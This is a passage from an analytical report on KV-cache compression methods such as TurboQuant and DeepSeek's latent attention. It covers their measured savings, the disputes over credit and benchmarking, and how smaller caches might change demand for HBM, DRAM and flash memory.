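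Latent attention alone made DeepSeek's cache 5.6 times smaller, close to the sixfold reduction that Google advertised for TurboQuant almost two years later. The two methods can work together because latent attention stores fewer numbers, while quantization uses fewer bits for each number. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) estimates that combining latent attention with four-bit storage could make a cache up to 11 times smaller than in models whose attention heads share keys and values.

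DeepSeek's models also used a smaller cache, although the alarm about them centred on the cost of training. They brought a saving of this size to a popular product, yet memory became scarcer over the following year. This doesn't prove that smaller caches are harmless to memory makers, because DeepSeek's models accounted for only part of the world's AI use.

### Smaller caches in DeepSeek's 2026 models

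DeepSeek reduced the cache much further in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that for a text of a million tokens, the larger of the two V4 models needs 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed, and the smaller, V4-Flash, needs 7%. Both combine the entries for several neighbouring tokens into one. V4.1-Flash, released in September, also lets several layers share stored entries and uses four-bit numbers.

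| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | about 389,000 bytes | 50 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69,000 bytes | 8.8 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 bytes | 9.0 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 bytes | 0.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.1 GB |

The V2 and V3 figures assume two bytes per number. The figures for the V4 models leave out a small store for the most recent tokens, which does not grow as the text gets longer.

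V4.1-Flash needs 437 times less cache per token than DeepSeek's first large model, a far larger reduction than the one Google publicised in March. DeepSeek still named the memory taken up by caches as one of the main obstacles to lowering its costs. It explained that customers increasingly use AI agents, which work on a task for a long time and build up very long texts. These longer texts had evidently offset part of the earlier savings.

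DeepSeek also made the model larger. V4-Flash has 284 billion weights and V4.1-Flash has 552 billion, not counting 196 billion more in a separate lookup memory. If the extra 268 billion weights take half a byte each, as most of V4's weights do, they add 134 GB. A million-token conversation needs about 2.7 GB less cache than before, so an operator would have to run about 50 of them at once on each copy of the weights before the new model used less memory in total. A large service could easily do this, but a small one might need more memory than before.

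Operators can also use the memory they save to cache more data. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) stored DeepSeek-R1's cache in four bits per number instead of eight but kept the amount of cache memory the same. The server could then keep more past conversations and recalculated fewer of them. The wait before the answer began was up to 3.5 times shorter for the slowest tenth of requests. The experiment held memory constant by design, so it doesn't show what a company trying to cut its costs would do.

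Investors reacted to V4.1-Flash on 11 September 2026, when SK Hynix fell by 2.2% and Samsung by 3.5%, according to Taipei Times' *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers’ stocks with demand doubts* (2026). As in March, there was other bad news. The newspaper also mentioned fears of higher American interest rates, and *AI模型稱節省記憶體 三星、SK海力士股價應聲下跌* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the fall, added weak American technology shares and higher oil prices. Ha SeokKeun of Eugene Asset Management expected new models from companies such as Meta and OpenAI to matter more, because they would increase the use of AI.

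SK Hynix had lost 6.2% on 26 March, nearly three times the September fall. If investors had been judging the technology alone, the larger fall would probably have come in September, because V4.1-Flash was a finished model that already used its smaller cache, whereas TurboQuant had hardly been used outside research. Investors may have learned from the earlier scares, or they may already have been less optimistic. Both Korean companies' shares were already more than 25% below their records and traded at only about four times the coming year's expected earnings.

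Cheap AI models also contributed to a larger sell-off that summer. On 28 July, Samsung and SK Hynix fell by as much as 9.5%, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026). Investors were also worried about Chinese chip makers and about Nvidia possibly providing $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI project, so the effect of more efficient AI is no easier to isolate in July than in March.

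### What the DeepSeek precedent can predict

An investor who bought Micron shares after the March sell-off because Nvidia had recovered from DeepSeek would have made a large profit by October 2026. 格隆汇's *存储股崩了，发生了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article about a new slump in memory shares, puts Micron at just under $1,000 that month, about two and a half times its price on the day of Google's post, despite a fall of almost a fifth since June. SK Hynix had fallen 45% from its June high. The article's explanations for the slump include the end of large share buybacks, a Chinese competitor's progress in DRAM and a 20% drop in smartphone shipments.

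The recovery in Korean shares in April is weak evidence for the reasoning behind the forecast, because much of it came from hopes of peace with Iran, which had nothing to do with whether efficient AI needs more memory. Nvidia's recovery was also only a single case. An investor could just as well have taken the memory slump that followed the industry's confident promises of 2022 as the precedent, and reached a different forecast.

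It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's efficiency contributed to the growth in data-centre spending. Companies had made large plans before the sell-off. Microsoft said on 3 January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year, and Mark Zuckerberg said on 24 January, the last trading day before Nvidia's fall, that Meta would invest $60–65 billion in 2025. Competition between AI companies, new reasoning models and a growing number of users all gave them reasons to spend more. Without DeepSeek, they might have spent nearly as much, or even more.

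The rise in demand for Nvidia's processors that Patel and colleagues reported is better evidence because it came within days and has a plausible explanation. But the evidence covers a very short period, and people may have wanted the processors because R1 was new and good, not only because it was efficient.

Even if efficiency did help Nvidia, the same may not be true for memory makers, because TurboQuant directly reduces the memory each request needs. If every operator achieved a sixfold saving, caches would have to hold six times as much text in total to fill as much memory as before. Nvidia's recovery doesn't show whether use would grow that much, or how soon.

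## What TurboQuant compresses and by how much

TurboQuant quantizes the keys and values in the KV cache but not the model's weights. Zandieh and Mirrokni described the method in a 2025 paper with Majid Daliri and Majid Hadian. The memory saving claimed in the paper is smaller than the one in the blog post that investors read.

### Rotating and rounding

The method treats each key or value as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in most of the paper's tests, each vector has 128 numbers. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The server stores this length separately and divides the vector by it, so every vector it compresses has length 1.

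Simple rounding works badly when a few numbers are much larger than the rest, because a grid wide enough for the large ones is too coarse for the small ones. TurboQuant avoids this by multiplying every vector by the same random rotation matrix. Rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, but spreads large numbers across a vector's coordinates. For example, one possible rotation turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

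Each rotated number is a random mixture of all the original ones, so its distribution is known in advance, whatever the original vector was. For a vector of d numbers, the probability of a value x is proportional to (1 − x²)^((d−3)/2). When d is large, this is very close to a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. When d is 128, the standard deviation is 0.088, and about 95% of the rotated numbers lie between −0.18 and 0.18.

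This makes it possible to work out the best rounding values once, before any data arrive. At b bits per number there are 2^b values, which form the codebook. TurboQuant uses the values that minimise the average squared error. For a vector of 128 numbers at two bits each, the four values are about ±0.040 and ±0.133. A rotated number of 0.10 is closest to 0.133, so the server stores the two-bit position of 0.133 in the codebook. To restore the vector, the server looks up the values, reverses the rotation and multiplies by the stored length.

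Many earlier methods fit the grid to the data instead. They divide the cache into small blocks and store constants for each block, such as its smallest value and the step size. Two 16-bit constants for every 32 numbers add one bit per number, and two for every 16 add two bits. Zandieh and Mirrokni put the usual overhead at one or two bits per number, which is a lot when the numbers themselves take only three. TurboQuant needs no block constants because one codebook suits every rotated vector. It stores each vector's length, but a 16-bit length shared by 128 numbers adds only an eighth of a bit to each. It also needs no sample data to tune the codebook, which is useful because the server creates the cache while a user is waiting.

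### The extra bit for the remaining error

A model decides how much attention to pay to an earlier token by multiplying each number in the token's key by the matching number in a "query" vector and adding up the results. This sum is called an inner product. Rounding to the codebook makes inner products too small on average. At one bit they average 2/π, or 64%, of their true size. The shortfall equals the average squared error, so it shrinks to about 12% at two bits and 1% at four.

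A second version of TurboQuant removes this bias. If the budget is b bits per number, it rounds with b − 1 bits and subtracts the restored vector from the original, which leaves a residual. It multiplies the residual by another random matrix and keeps only the sign of each result, using the last bit. This step is the Quantized Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, or QJL. If x̃ is the restored vector, r the residual, S the random matrix and y the query, the estimate of the inner product is

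⟨y, x̃⟩ + (√(π/2) / d) × ‖r‖ × ⟨Sy, sign(Sr)⟩

where ‖r‖ is the residual's length, which the server also stores. Individual estimates can be too high or too low, but they are right on average.

The QJL correction makes individual estimates noisier and uses one bit that would otherwise go to the rounding. In the paper's tests, the version with QJL estimated inner products better at low bit widths, while plain rounding did better at higher ones. The blog post presents QJL as one of TurboQuant's two key steps, but the paper doesn't specify which version produced its KV cache results. Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant* that open-source developers found QJL could make attention worse because the model's later calculations amplify the noise.

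The blog post also calls the rounding stage "the PolarQuant method", after a related technique that converts pairs of numbers into a distance and an angle. The paper's algorithm has no such conversion, and PolarQuant appears in the paper's experiments as a competing method.

### How close the error is to the minimum

Zandieh and Mirrokni prove that plain rounding gives a vector of length 1 an average squared error of at most (√3π/2) × 1/4^b, or about 2.7/4^b. They also use Claude Shannon's information theory to prove that no method can guarantee an error below 1/4^b for every vector. Each extra bit divides both limits by four.

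Suppose a key has a length of 10. At two bits, the paper gives an error of 0.117, so the squared error is 0.117 × 10² = 11.7, and the restored key is typically √11.7, or about 3.4, away from the original. At four bits, the error is 0.009 and the distance is about 0.9. The table shows this distance as a share of the vector's length. It also shows how large the 42 GB cache that Llama-3-70B needs for 128,000 tokens would be at each bit width, excluding the space for the stored vector lengths.

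| Bits per number | Theoretical minimum error | TurboQuant's error | Typical distance from the original | Size of the 42 GB cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 60% | 2.6 GB |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.117 | 34% | 5.3 GB |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 0.03 | 17% | 7.9 GB |
| 4 | 0.0039 | 0.009 | 9% | 10.5 GB |

Each extra bit per number cuts the error by a factor of four, so a factor of 2.7 in error corresponds to only about 0.7 bits. Even a perfect method with the same guarantee for every vector could therefore save at most that much per number over TurboQuant. Larger savings would require a different approach, such as storing fewer numbers, as DeepSeek's models do, or exploiting patterns in real caches.

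The abstract mentions only the factor of 2.7, which does not apply to the version with QJL. Giving up one bit of rounding multiplies the error bound by four, and the noise from QJL multiplies it by π/2, so the proven bound for inner products is about 17 times the theoretical minimum. The errors the paper lists for one to four bits are between 6 and 12 times the minimum.

### The original tests

A small error in the vectors matters only if it changes the model's answers. Zandieh and Mirrokni tested this on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks that includes answering questions, summarising documents and completing code. They compared TurboQuant with PolarQuant and KIVI, an established method of cache quantization. The scores are for Llama-3.1-8B.

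| Method | Bits per number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 16 | 50.06 |
| KIVI | 5 | 50.16 |
| PolarQuant | 3.9 | 49.78 |
| TurboQuant | 3.5 | 50.06 |
| KIVI | 3 | 48.50 |
| TurboQuant | 2.5 | 49.44 |

KIVI scored slightly higher at five bits than the model did without compression, so differences of a tenth of a point are probably chance. TurboQuant's exact tie with the uncompressed model at 3.5 bits is also partly luck, since it lost half a point on summaries and gained it back on other tasks. Still, the result supports the paper's claim that 3.5 bits cause no overall loss on these tasks. At 2.5 bits the average fell by 0.62 points, and summaries fell most, from 26.55 to 24.80. A second model, which the paper calls Ministral-7B, lost 0.27 points at 2.5 bits. TurboQuant's test was slightly harder than its competitors' because it compressed the model's output as well as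 the prompt.

The half bits arise because the method gives more bits to positions in the vectors that tend to hold unusually large numbers. In the 2.5-bit setting, the server stores 32 of the 128 positions with three bits each and the other 96 with two. The paper gives the average as (32 × 3 + 96 × 2)/128 = 2.5, but the sum comes to 2.25. Gao and colleagues get 2.5 by adding two 16-bit scaling numbers per vector, one for each group of positions, so the method does carry a small overhead of a quarter of a bit per stored number.

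The other main test was "needle in a haystack", in which the model must find one sentence hidden in a long document. Zandieh and Mirrokni used documents of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens and allowed each method a quarter of the usual cache memory. TurboQuant matched the uncompressed model, while KIVI did worse, as did SnapKV and PyramidKV, two methods that save memory by discarding tokens.

These are good results for a method that needs no retraining, but they come from small models. The longest document was about a tenth of the million tokens that leading models accepted by 2026, and a longer text contains more wrong keys that a model could pick instead of the right one.

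### "At least 6x" and "up to 8x"

In the blog post, Zandieh and Mirrokni claim that TurboQuant reduces cache memory by "at least 6x" on needle-in-a-haystack tests. The paper gives lower figures: fourfold or a little more for its needle test, at least 4.5 times for LongBench, and more than five times in its introduction. Caches normally use 16 bits per number, so using 3.5 bits makes them 4.6 times smaller (16/3.5). The post also claims that three bits cause no loss of accuracy, which would make caches 5.3 times smaller. In the paper's LongBench results, only the 2.5-bit setting gives more than a sixfold reduction, at 6.4 times, and the paper reports "marginal quality degradation" at that setting. Zandieh and Mirrokni don't explain in the post which setting or starting point the sixfold figure refers to.

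Gao and colleagues repeated the needle test on Llama-3.1-8B with plain rounding. The uncompressed model scored 0.987 out of 1. TurboQuant scored 0.962 with 3.5-bit keys but only 0.709 with 2.5-bit keys, and the 2.5-bit setting averaged 0.615 on documents longer than 32,000 tokens. Both settings stored the values with two bits, so the whole cache shrank nearly sixfold with 3.5-bit keys and about sevenfold with 2.5-bit keys, ignoring any constants stored with the values. A nearly sixfold saving may therefore be possible with a small loss of accuracy, but there is little room to compress further. Gao and colleagues developed a competing method, RaBitQ, and had to fix bugs in the released TurboQuant code before it would run, so their result isn't neutral evidence. However, they published their code and ran both methods in the same framework.

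The "up to 8x" figure, from a chart in the blog post, is the speed-up for one step of the model's work, computing the attention scores between a query and the stored keys on an H100. The chart compares four-bit keys with 32-bit keys, and the speed-up matches the reduction in the data the processor has to fetch (32/4 = 8). Compared with the usual 16-bit keys, the same reasoning gives a factor of four. The figure excludes reading the model's weights, combining the values and the rest of the arithmetic. If computing the scores took a fifth of the total time, making that step eight times faster would shorten the whole job by only 17.5%.

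Press reports often applied these figures too widely. VentureBeat reported in its headline that TurboQuant speeds up AI memory eightfold and cuts costs by 50%, although neither the paper nor the blog post contains an estimate of cost savings. Google is partly responsible for the mistaken reports that the model itself would shrink, because its blog post mentions "a high reduction in model size" in the same sentence as the cache. The post's statement that TurboQuant works "without requiring training" means that an operator can apply it to a finished model, not that training gets cheaper.

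### The dispute over credit

The day after the blog post, Amit Portnoy commented on the forum Hacker News about Zandieh and Mirrokni's announcement. He is a co-author of DRIVE, a 2021 method that also rotates vectors at random before rounding them. DRIVE compresses the messages that computers exchange when they train a model together. Portnoy asked that TurboQuant cite DRIVE and added that he had presented the work in a private talk at Google soon after it came out. He didn't suggest that Zandieh, Mirrokni or their co-authors had attended.

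In April, Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed case in *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*. They show that TurboQuant's plain version is a special case of EDEN, their 2022 extension of DRIVE to any number of bits. Both methods rotate the vector, round it to the same codebook and rotate it back. EDEN then multiplies the result by a scaling factor calculated for each vector, whereas TurboQuant in effect always uses a factor of 1. For vectors of 128 numbers, EDEN's factor reduces the squared error by only 0.13% at one bit and 2.25% at four, so for plain rounding the two methods are practically the same.

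The difference is much larger when inner-product estimates must be correct on average. EDEN achieves this with a different scaling factor instead of a QJL step, so it can use all its bits for rounding. Ben-Basat and colleagues found that EDEN was more accurate at two bits than TurboQuant with QJL was at three.

RaBitQ, a 2024 method, compresses vectors for search engines, another use for which Google promotes TurboQuant. Both methods begin with a random rotation. Gao, whose team developed RaBitQ, had objected earlier, in the March 2026 paper *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, that the TurboQuant paper left out RaBitQ's rotation and described RaBitQ merely as a grid-based method. He reported that Daliri had asked his team in January 2025 for help with a translation of their code, so the TurboQuant team knew how RaBitQ worked.

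Daliri replied on OpenReview, the site where ICLR publishes its reviews. According to Machine Heart's *TurboQuant’s Alleged Misconduct*, he argued that random rotation was a standard technique older than RaBitQ, and that TurboQuant's new contribution was deriving the exact distribution of the rotated numbers and the best codebook for it. He was right about rotation. *A Note on Scaling in Randomly Rotated Quantization* (2026) also cites other predecessors in signal processing that studied rounding after similar transformations.

 

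His claim about the distribution is weaker, because the DRIVE paper had already derived that distribution and EDEN had used the matching codebook. DRIVE and EDEN also count against Gao's claim that RaBitQ was the first to combine random rotation with vector quantization. Gao and colleagues have since acknowledged both as related earlier work.

### The dispute over how RaBitQ was tested

The TurboQuant paper reports that compressing 100,000 vectors of 1,536 numbers each took RaBitQ 2,268 seconds and TurboQuant 0.0013 seconds, a ratio of about 1.7 million. TurboQuant ran on an Nvidia A100. RaBitQ ran on a single core of an ordinary processor, using the TurboQuant authors' own Python translation instead of the published C++ code. Gao quotes a May 2025 email in which Daliri confirmed the single core, writing that "multiprocessing was indeed disabled". The paper said that RaBitQ ran on an ordinary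 processor but did not mention the single core or the translation.

The TurboQuant paper justified the choice of hardware by stating that RaBitQ's design made it impossible to use an AI processor. Shi, Gao and colleagues have since built a version that runs on one, described in *GPU-Native Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with IVF-RaBitQ* (2026), and it is now part of an Nvidia software library. When Gao and colleagues ran both methods on an A100, RaBitQ was 1.2 to 1.8 times faster. They also found that the released TurboQuant code took up to about a hundred times longer than the TurboQuant paper had reported.

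Machine Heart reports that Daliri called the speed comparison inessential because the paper was about the trade-off between compression and quality. That fairly describes the KV cache results, which don't depend on the speed comparison. But the paper also advertised near-instant processing as an advantage for search, and the comparison was central to that claim.

Gao's remaining objection was to the TurboQuant paper's description of RaBitQ's theoretical guarantees as "suboptimal, likely due to loose analysis". Gao, Gou and colleagues (2025) had proved in *Practical and Asymptotically Optimal Quantization of High-Dimensional Vectors in Euclidean Space* that the number of bits RaBitQ needs grows no faster than the theoretical optimum, and *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) restates that guarantee. Daliri conceded the point and promised a correction, but complained that the critics had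 spoken up only once TurboQuant was famous. Gao's timeline contradicts this, since his team raised the problems by email in May 2025 and wrote to the conference's organisers that November.

Dettmers (2026), a specialist in quantization, wrote in May that he and others could not replicate the paper's results. Other methods can still compress the KV cache. In Gao and colleagues' needle test with 2.5-bit keys, RaBitQ scored 0.951 and TurboQuant scored 0.709. If older methods work as well or better, much of the saving that alarmed investors in March 2026 had been available for years.

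## How a smaller cache changes the number of chips needed

A model's weights share the server's memory with the cache, and TurboQuant leaves the weights as they are. Making the cache six times smaller therefore doesn't make the whole memory requirement six times smaller. If the cache takes up a share s of the memory in use, and compression makes it c times smaller, total memory use falls by

s × (1 − 1/c)

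For example, if the cache fills half the memory and shrinks to a quarter of its size, the saving is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5% of the memory. Even perfect compression could save no more than s, the cache's share of memory.

At 3.5 bits per number, the higher of the two settings that Zandieh and Mirrokni tested, c is about 4.6 and the cache shrinks by 78%. Any other method that reaches 3.5 bits would shrink the cache by the same amount.

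### A 70-billion-weight model on one server

At 16 bits, the 70-billion-weight Llama model needs 327,680 bytes of cache per token (2 × 80 layers × 8 key-value heads × a head dimension of 128 × 2 bytes). A text of 131,072 tokens, usually written as "128K", needs 43 GB of cache.

A typical server with eight H100 processors has 640 GB of HBM. The weights take 141 GB of it, based on the exact count of 70.55 billion parameters in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026). The remaining 499 GB has room for 11 caches of 43 GB. At 3.5 bits per value, a cache takes 9.4 GB, so 53 fit.

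These figures exclude workspace, the memory a server needs for intermediate results. *Minima-KV* (2026) also lists scaling constants, partly empty storage blocks and the memory that the software keeps free. Setting aside a tenth of the HBM for all this would lower the two totals to 10 and 46 but barely change their ratio.

If the number of users stays at 11, compression cuts the memory needed for the weights and caches from 613 GB to 244 GB, or by 60%. With 16 users who have only 4,096 tokens each, the total falls from 162 GB to 146 GB, or by 10%. The compression is equally strong in both cases, but the saving is smaller in the second because the cache makes up only 13% of the memory in use before compression, compared with 77% in the first.

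For a given model, the cache's share of memory depends on the total number of tokens across all conversations. Singh calculates that this model's cache becomes larger than its weights at about 427,000 tokens, whether they belong to one user or a hundred.

| Users and length of text | Tokens in total | Cache at 16 bits | Cache's share of memory | Saving from 16 to 3.5 bits | Saving from 8 to 3.5 bits |
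|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 users, 4,096 tokens each | 65,536 | 21 GB | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| 16 users, 32,768 tokens each | 524,288 | 172 GB | 55% | 43% | 21% |
| 11 users, 131,072 tokens each | 1,441,792 | 472 GB | 77% | 60% | 35% |

A service that handles short texts can still have a large cache if it has many users at once. About 370 users with 4,096 tokens each would fill the same server, with the cache taking up 78% of its memory. The 10% saving applies to a server with few users, which an operator might run because it has few customers or wants very fast answers.

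### Fewer processors or more users

An operator that wants less HBM has to buy fewer processors. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 31* (2026) points out that HBM is attached to the processor and can't be expanded after manufacture. It can't be removed either. Chip designers could give future processors less HBM, but that would take years to affect sales.

An operator can only remove whole processors, so the share of processors saved can differ from the share of memory saved. The 11 long conversations need all eight H100s before compression. Afterwards they need 244 GB, slightly more than three H100s can hold, so the operator needs four and saves 50% of the HBM instead of 60%. The 16 short conversations need three H100s before compression and two afterwards, so a 10% saving in memory removes a third of the processors. On Nvidia's newer B200, which has 192 GB, the short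 conversations fit on one processor even without compression, so compression saves none.

The operator might also keep all eight processors and use the freed memory. The processors must read the weights and every active cache for each new token, so the time per token is at least the number of bytes read divided by the memory speed. The upper limits in the last column use Singh's figure of 3.35 TB per second for each H100.

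| Cache | H100s | Users with 131,072 tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 8 | 11 | 44 |
| 3.5 bits | 4 | 11 | 55 |
| 3.5 bits | 8 | 11 | 110 |
| 3.5 bits | 8 | 53 | 42 |

Real servers are slower than the comparison assumes, partly because they spend time decompressing the numbers and passing data between processors. Under the comparison's assumptions, compression could let the operator halve its hardware without slowing the answers, make them about two and a half times as fast, or serve nearly five times as many people at almost the original speed.

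The last option is less attractive for some services, because these speeds cover only the writing of answers. The server must first process each prompt, and its arithmetic capacity limits how fast it can do so. A new 131,072-token prompt requires about 41 million billion operations, which would occupy eight H100s for at least five seconds. Processing 53 such prompts would take more than four and a half minutes, during which each user's answer could grow by about 11,500 tokens. If answers are much shorter than that, they finish before the server has processed enough new prompts to replace them, and some of the memory stays empty.

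For the uncompressed server with its 11 users, the corresponding length is about 2,500 tokens. A service that writes one-page summaries of new documents is therefore already limited by arithmetic, and a smaller cache would not help it serve more people. Reasoning models can benefit because their output averages tens of thousands of tokens per question, according to Nvidia data reproduced in TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026). Agents can also benefit, since they return to the same text many times and the server can reuse the cache for that text.

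An operator that already owns its servers has good reason to use them fully, since giving up half the processors would not recover what it paid for them. Operators have more choice with new orders. According to Counterpoint Research, they choose between adapting a model to the hardware they have and buying hardware to reach the performance they want. They must also decide whether to prepare for typical use or for the worst case, in which many customers submit very long texts at once. Compression reduces the memory needed for the worst case, so some operators may accept longer texts without changing their orders.

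Kim Woo-hyun, SK Hynix's finance chief, expects operators to use the freed memory. Mujtaba reports in *Everyone Thought Google’s TurboQuant Would Solve The Memory Crisis* that Kim said memory-saving techniques were developing in a way that maximises how much context each unit of memory can handle. SK Hynix sells memory and so has an interest in this forecast, but it accurately describes one of the options. The operator in the example would need about 42 more users for every 11 it has to keep as many processors busy as before, and cheaper AI may or may not attract that many.

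### Caches that are already small

All these savings assume a cache with 16 bits per number, but some operators already use 8. At 8 bits, the server can hold 23 of the long conversations before TurboQuant is applied, so going to 3.5 bits multiplies the number of users by 2.3 instead of 4.8. Total memory falls by 35% instead of 60% for the 11 users, and by only 4% for the 16 users with short texts.

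Quantizing the weights has the opposite effect, because the cache then takes up a larger share of memory. With 8-bit weights, compressing the 16-bit cache for the 16 short conversations would save 18% of memory instead of 10%. Operators who want to save memory often quantize both, so the cache's share has to be calculated for each combination.

The model's design makes a larger difference. The table repeats the example of 11 users with 131,072 tokens each for three newer models, assuming 3.5 bits would work equally well on their caches. It uses one byte per weight for DeepSeek-V3 and two for the others. The cache sizes come from *Minima-KV* for Qwen and from *KV-LTM* (2026) for DeepSeek and Kimi.

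| Model | Weights | Cache at 16 bits | Tokens at which the cache equals the weights | Total saving at 3.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 141 GB | 472 GB | 0.4 million | 60% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 94 GB | 0.8 million | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 GB | 101 GB | 9.5 million | 10% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 96 GB | 12 GB | 11.9 million | 8% |

Only 16 of Qwen's 64 layers and 7 of Kimi's 27 keep an ordinary cache that grows with the conversation. The other layers use a fixed-size store for each conversation, which the table leaves out and cache compression would not shrink. DeepSeek-V3 has a great many weights, but latent attention keeps its cache small.

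DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need even less memory for these 11 users' caches, only about 1.3 GB. That is less than half a per cent of the total if its weights need half a byte each. The model already stores its caches in four-bit form, so TurboQuant would save almost no memory.

A busy service running one copy of DeepSeek-V3 for hundreds of people can reach 10 million tokens, so compression still has some value for such models. But an estimate based on Llama's 60% would greatly exaggerate the effect on an industry moving to these designs. It would also credit TurboQuant with savings that the models' developers had already made.

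### Where caches go when HBM is full

When a user stops to think or goes home for the night, the server doesn't need that user's cache until the conversation resumes. The operator can delete the cache and process the whole text again later, or move it to cheaper memory. According to TrendForce, Nvidia's Dynamo software, released in March 2025, moves less active caches from HBM to the ordinary DRAM beside the server's main processor, then to flash drives in the same server, and then to larger stores of flash that many servers share.

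One rack of Nvidia's CMX system, a shared store announced in January 2026, has about 9,600 TB of flash, as much as the total HBM in 15,000 eight-processor H100 servers. It could hold about 220,000 of the 43 GB caches, or about a million if they were compressed to 3.5 bits.

Caches in active use still have to be in HBM. Even the connection between a server's AI processors and its ordinary DRAM carries only about 64 GB per second, by Singh's figures, roughly a fiftieth of the speed of an H100's HBM. That is fast enough to move a cache once, when the user returns, but not for every token.

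DeepSeek spreads its cache across several kinds of memory. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the previous model, V4, kept caches on flash drives for more than 72 hours. Nearly half of that space went to a detailed record of the most recent tokens, which was useful only for a few minutes while a conversation was active. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek moved this record to ordinary DRAM, where it uses a tenth of each machine's capacity, and deletes it after a few minutes. The longer-lasting part stays on flash but takes up a quarter of the space it did before. For the same work, the cache on flash fell to about an eighth of its previous size, while the main cache in HBM fell to a quarter.

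### The disagreement over HBM and flash

Most analysts thought demand for HBM was safe, so the disagreement was mainly about cheaper memory. TrendForce News' *Decoding Google’s TurboQuant* reported Morgan Stanley's view that the method did not affect training or the weights, which sit in HBM, and would let the same hardware handle texts four to eight times as long. Bloomberg Intelligence also considered HBM safe and saw more risk for NAND flash. TrendForce's *TurboQuant Reshapes AI Inference* (2026) predicted that HBM needs would hold up and that DRAM and flash would get large upgrades.

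Morgan Stanley was right about the weights, but HBM also holds active caches. In the example with 11 long conversations, the caches fill more than three quarters of the HBM in use, and compressing them would halve the number of processors the operator needs. Demand for HBM would hold up only if operators use the freed space, their caches were small to begin with, or they need the processors for arithmetic anyway. The upper end of the bank's range for longer texts, an eightfold increase, is also optimistic. It would require two bits per number, fewer than in either setting of TurboQuant's main tests. At 3.5 bits, the same memory holds 4.6 times as much text.

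The case that flash is more exposed than HBM is stronger than it first appears, because if use stays the same, compression reduces the need for overflow memory first. Suppose 40 people take turns using the server, each with a conversation of 131,072 tokens. At 16 bits, HBM has room for 11 caches, and the other 29 need 1,246 GB of DRAM or flash. At 3.5 bits, all 40 fit in HBM with space to spare. The operator still has its eight processors and all their HBM, but no longer needs any of the cheaper memory for these users.

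This applies less to caches that operators keep for days, because no server has enough HBM to hold them at any realistic level of compression. These caches also shrink by 78%, so an operator could buy less flash, or use the same amount to keep each cache 4.6 times as long. That would extend DeepSeek's 72 hours to about two weeks. DeepSeek apparently did not use its own savings to keep caches longer, since it still promises to keep them for at least 72 hours with V4.1-Flash. Its total flash use may still have grown if it had more customers or longer conversations.

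The simple saving formula leaves out a mechanism that supports TrendForce's forecast. A smaller cache loads faster, so cheap memory becomes useful for more purposes. Reading the 43 GB cache from a flash card at 4 GB per second, the speed Ma and Patterson give, takes almost 11 seconds. Eight H100s could, at best, process the original text again in about five, so an operator who wants fast answers would do better to delete the cache. Compressed to 3.5 bits, the cache loads in 2.3 seconds and becomes worth storing, which in this case gives flash a use it didn't have before.

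The advantage depends on the equipment. A server that reads from eight drives at once could load the uncompressed cache in 1.3 seconds, so its operator would have had reason to store the cache even without compression. For that operator, compression mainly reduces the space required. The faster loading supports TrendForce's view that flash can be used for new work, but it doesn't establish that the new work will need more space than compression frees by shrinking existing caches.

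TrendForce's description of the method also suggests it may not have examined the question closely. It calls TurboQuant "lossless dimensional compression" in its summary, but the method loses some precision and keeps every dimension, using fewer bits for each. TrendForce cites the Jevons paradox to support its forecast of expansion, and so assumes the growth in use that flash makers would need to benefit.

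In May, TrendForce (2026) gave a better reason to expect growth in flash, one that did not depend on TurboQuant. HBM costs too much to use for everything, hard disks are too slow, and AI services are producing more data. Digital Today similarly reported that growing caches were driving demand for high-capacity drives. If both are right, flash sales could rise strongly even if compression keeps them lower than they would otherwise be, so rising sales would be weak evidence of whether TurboQuant helped or hurt.

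The saving formula also gives an upper limit on how far demand for flash could fall. By August 2026, solid-state drives for data centres and other businesses took 48% of the world's flash supply, according to TechSpot's *Enterprise SSDs now consume 48% of global NAND flash supply*. If those drives held only 16-bit caches, compressing all of them to 3.5 bits would reduce demand for flash by 37%. The true figure must be far lower because the drives also hold documents, databases, training data and other data, though none of these sources estimates how much space caches occupy.

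According to 葉, investors in September read DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a warning about HBM. Going by the model's figures, they had more reason to worry about flash memory, where the cache shrank twice as much.

### Ordinary DRAM

The effect on demand for ordinary DRAM is harder to predict, because less data overflows into it from HBM, but some data can move to it from flash, as DeepSeek's short-lived records did. Compression also barely affects the DRAM demand created by AI agents, which use the server's main processors to run programs, search files and call other services. TrendForce expects the ratio of main processors to AI processors in such systems to rise from between 1:4 and 1:8 to about 1:1, and each additional main processor needs its own DRAM.

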